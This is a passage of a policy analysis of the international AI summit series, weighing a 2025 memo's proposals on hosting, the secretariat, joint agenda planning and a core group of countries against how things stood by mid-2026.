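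The memo would divide the summits into two streams, which are unrelated to the diplomatic tracks. One would deal with the governance of advanced AI and include a fixed core group of countries and the leading companies, perhaps as observers. The other would deal with uses of AI in the public interest, with the host choosing the subjects and inviting a wider range of countries. Leaders would make their political declarations mainly in the stream on advanced AI.

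Regions would take turns hosting the summit, as they do for UN climate conferences, and countries within the region would submit bids. Members of the core group would vote on the bids two years ahead to leave time to prepare. A fixed rotation of countries, as in the G7, is simpler but can give the summit to a country that is not ready.

Velasco and colleagues considered three models for the secretariat. The lightest leaves everything to the host, perhaps with help from the previous and next hosts. The heaviest is a permanent, independent office, like the OECD's for GPAI, but China is not an OECD member and might not trust an office there. They preferred a small team that would stay on from one summit to the next and work with the host's staff. Most international bodies start with a treaty and a secretariat and then hold conferences, but the AI summits began with conferences, and they suggest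 adding staff only as needed.

Three successive hosts would plan together, an idea from the European Union, where three successive Council presidencies share an 18-month programme. They would work within a multi-year plan that a committee of core members would keep up to date, but each host would have the final say on the results of its own summit. Summits would take place every year. Between them, ministers and technical experts from the core group would meet to check progress on earlier promises, discuss an interim edition of the safety report and prepare the next summit.

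Such a meeting in autumn 2024 would have shown that the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds had produced no proposal, and there would still have been several months to write one. But the meeting would not have made governments agree on a threshold.

### What changed by mid-2026

"One Year Later", a July 2026 update in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), gives a fairly bleak assessment of the summits. It reports that they had become larger and attracted more countries, but that informal governance, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat still limited their long-term effect on policy.

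| Element | Proposal in 2025 | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Regional turns, bids and a vote two years ahead | Hosts known to 2028, but no formal selection process |
| Secretariat | Small team that stays on between summits | Ad hoc |
| Agenda | Three hosts plan together within a longer programme | Each host decides |
| Participation | Core group on advanced AI, wider group on public interest | Each host invites |
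| Frequency | Every year, with technical meetings in between | 12 months from Paris to New Delhi, 16 from there to Geneva; technical meetings still a proposal |

The clearest change is that governments have now named the three summit hosts the 2025 memo called for, though they took longer than the six months it proposed. This helps Switzerland and its successor prepare. But several governments were already interested in hosting, and there is no evidence that the memo influenced their decisions. The list of hosts fits ITU's 2025 description of a more structured series, but little else in the table does.

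The update argues again for the two streams, a more durable secretariat, joint planning and technical meetings. Like the memo, it aims to ensure that sustained work on advanced AI is not neglected in a broader summit series.

### The objection to fixed rules

Velasco and colleagues raise a difficulty with their own plan. They attribute part of the summits' success to each host's freedom to shape the event around national priorities. A president or prime minister with that freedom will put personal effort into the summit, and negotiators can use that effort to obtain promises from other governments. Fixed rules would protect continuity but might make hosting less attractive and deter countries that dislike being bound.

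The French and Indian governments each devoted months to preparing large summits on subjects they had chosen themselves, which supports the point about effort. But freedom to set the agenda has not guaranteed political interest. The Swiss government has that freedom and has still given up a meeting of leaders to save money. REAIM hosts have it too, and their latest text lost endorsements. By contrast, the UN Dialogue has fixed rules and a dull format, yet six heads of state or government came to Geneva.

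Much depends on which rules become fixed. A small team could keep a public list of past promises, with the date and the person responsible for each, without limiting the host's choice of subject. In late 2024, such a team would have had to ask the French government what was happening to the thresholds. Some governments may dislike this kind of tracking because it shows who has done nothing. That is a more convincing explanation for the lack of a secretariat than its cost, which would be small compared with that of a summit.

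A core group that decides on advanced AI would also make sense only if the United States joined, and the United States now objects to any international body that might end up governing AI. When the memo was written, the American government had signed both the Bletchley and the Seoul texts. A more modest group, whose members only compare how they test and supervise models, has a better chance, since the United States still belongs to the institutes' network and has agreed to talk to China.

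### The objection to a core group

The memo suggests who might belong to the core group: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Counting every EU member through the EU's seat, the list covers 37 of the UN's 193 member states, none of them from Africa or Latin America. Two of the eight states in the sample, Kenya and Brazil, are missing, although both signed the Bletchley Declaration and Kenya belongs to the network of institutes.

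Velasco and colleagues reply that the excluded countries already belong to universal bodies such as the UN and would have a voice in the wider stream. A small group is also more likely to agree on anything specific, and the record partly supports this. Twenty-seven countries in Seoul planned to define thresholds, while 86 in New Delhi endorsed voluntary projects. The list would also put the United States and China in the same standing group outside the UN, which none of the five groups in the sample does.

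The weak point in this reply is how it divides the subjects. Countries in the wider stream would discuss the benefits of AI, while the core group would decide on its most serious dangers. A dangerous model released in California or Hangzhou can be used against a hospital in Nairobi, and Kenya would have had no say in the threshold. China offers such countries founding membership of WAICO without conditions tied to their political system. Closing the main stream of the summits to them would strengthen the Chinese argument that the existing bodies are clubs for the rich.

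The memo's membership list also fits badly with its hosting rules. Only core members could bid to host, so regional turns would never reach Africa or Latin America unless the group admitted a member from one of those regions. The memo recommends neutral venues, but its rules would have prevented the Geneva summit because Switzerland is not on the list.

The plan can be fixed without losing its main advantage, because the memo allows members to revise the admission criteria periodically and includes developing regulation as one possible qualification. Kenya already has testers in the institutes' network, and Brazil belongs to GPAI. Adding both would bring the list to 18 members, still fewer than the governments that agreed on the Seoul ministers' plan.
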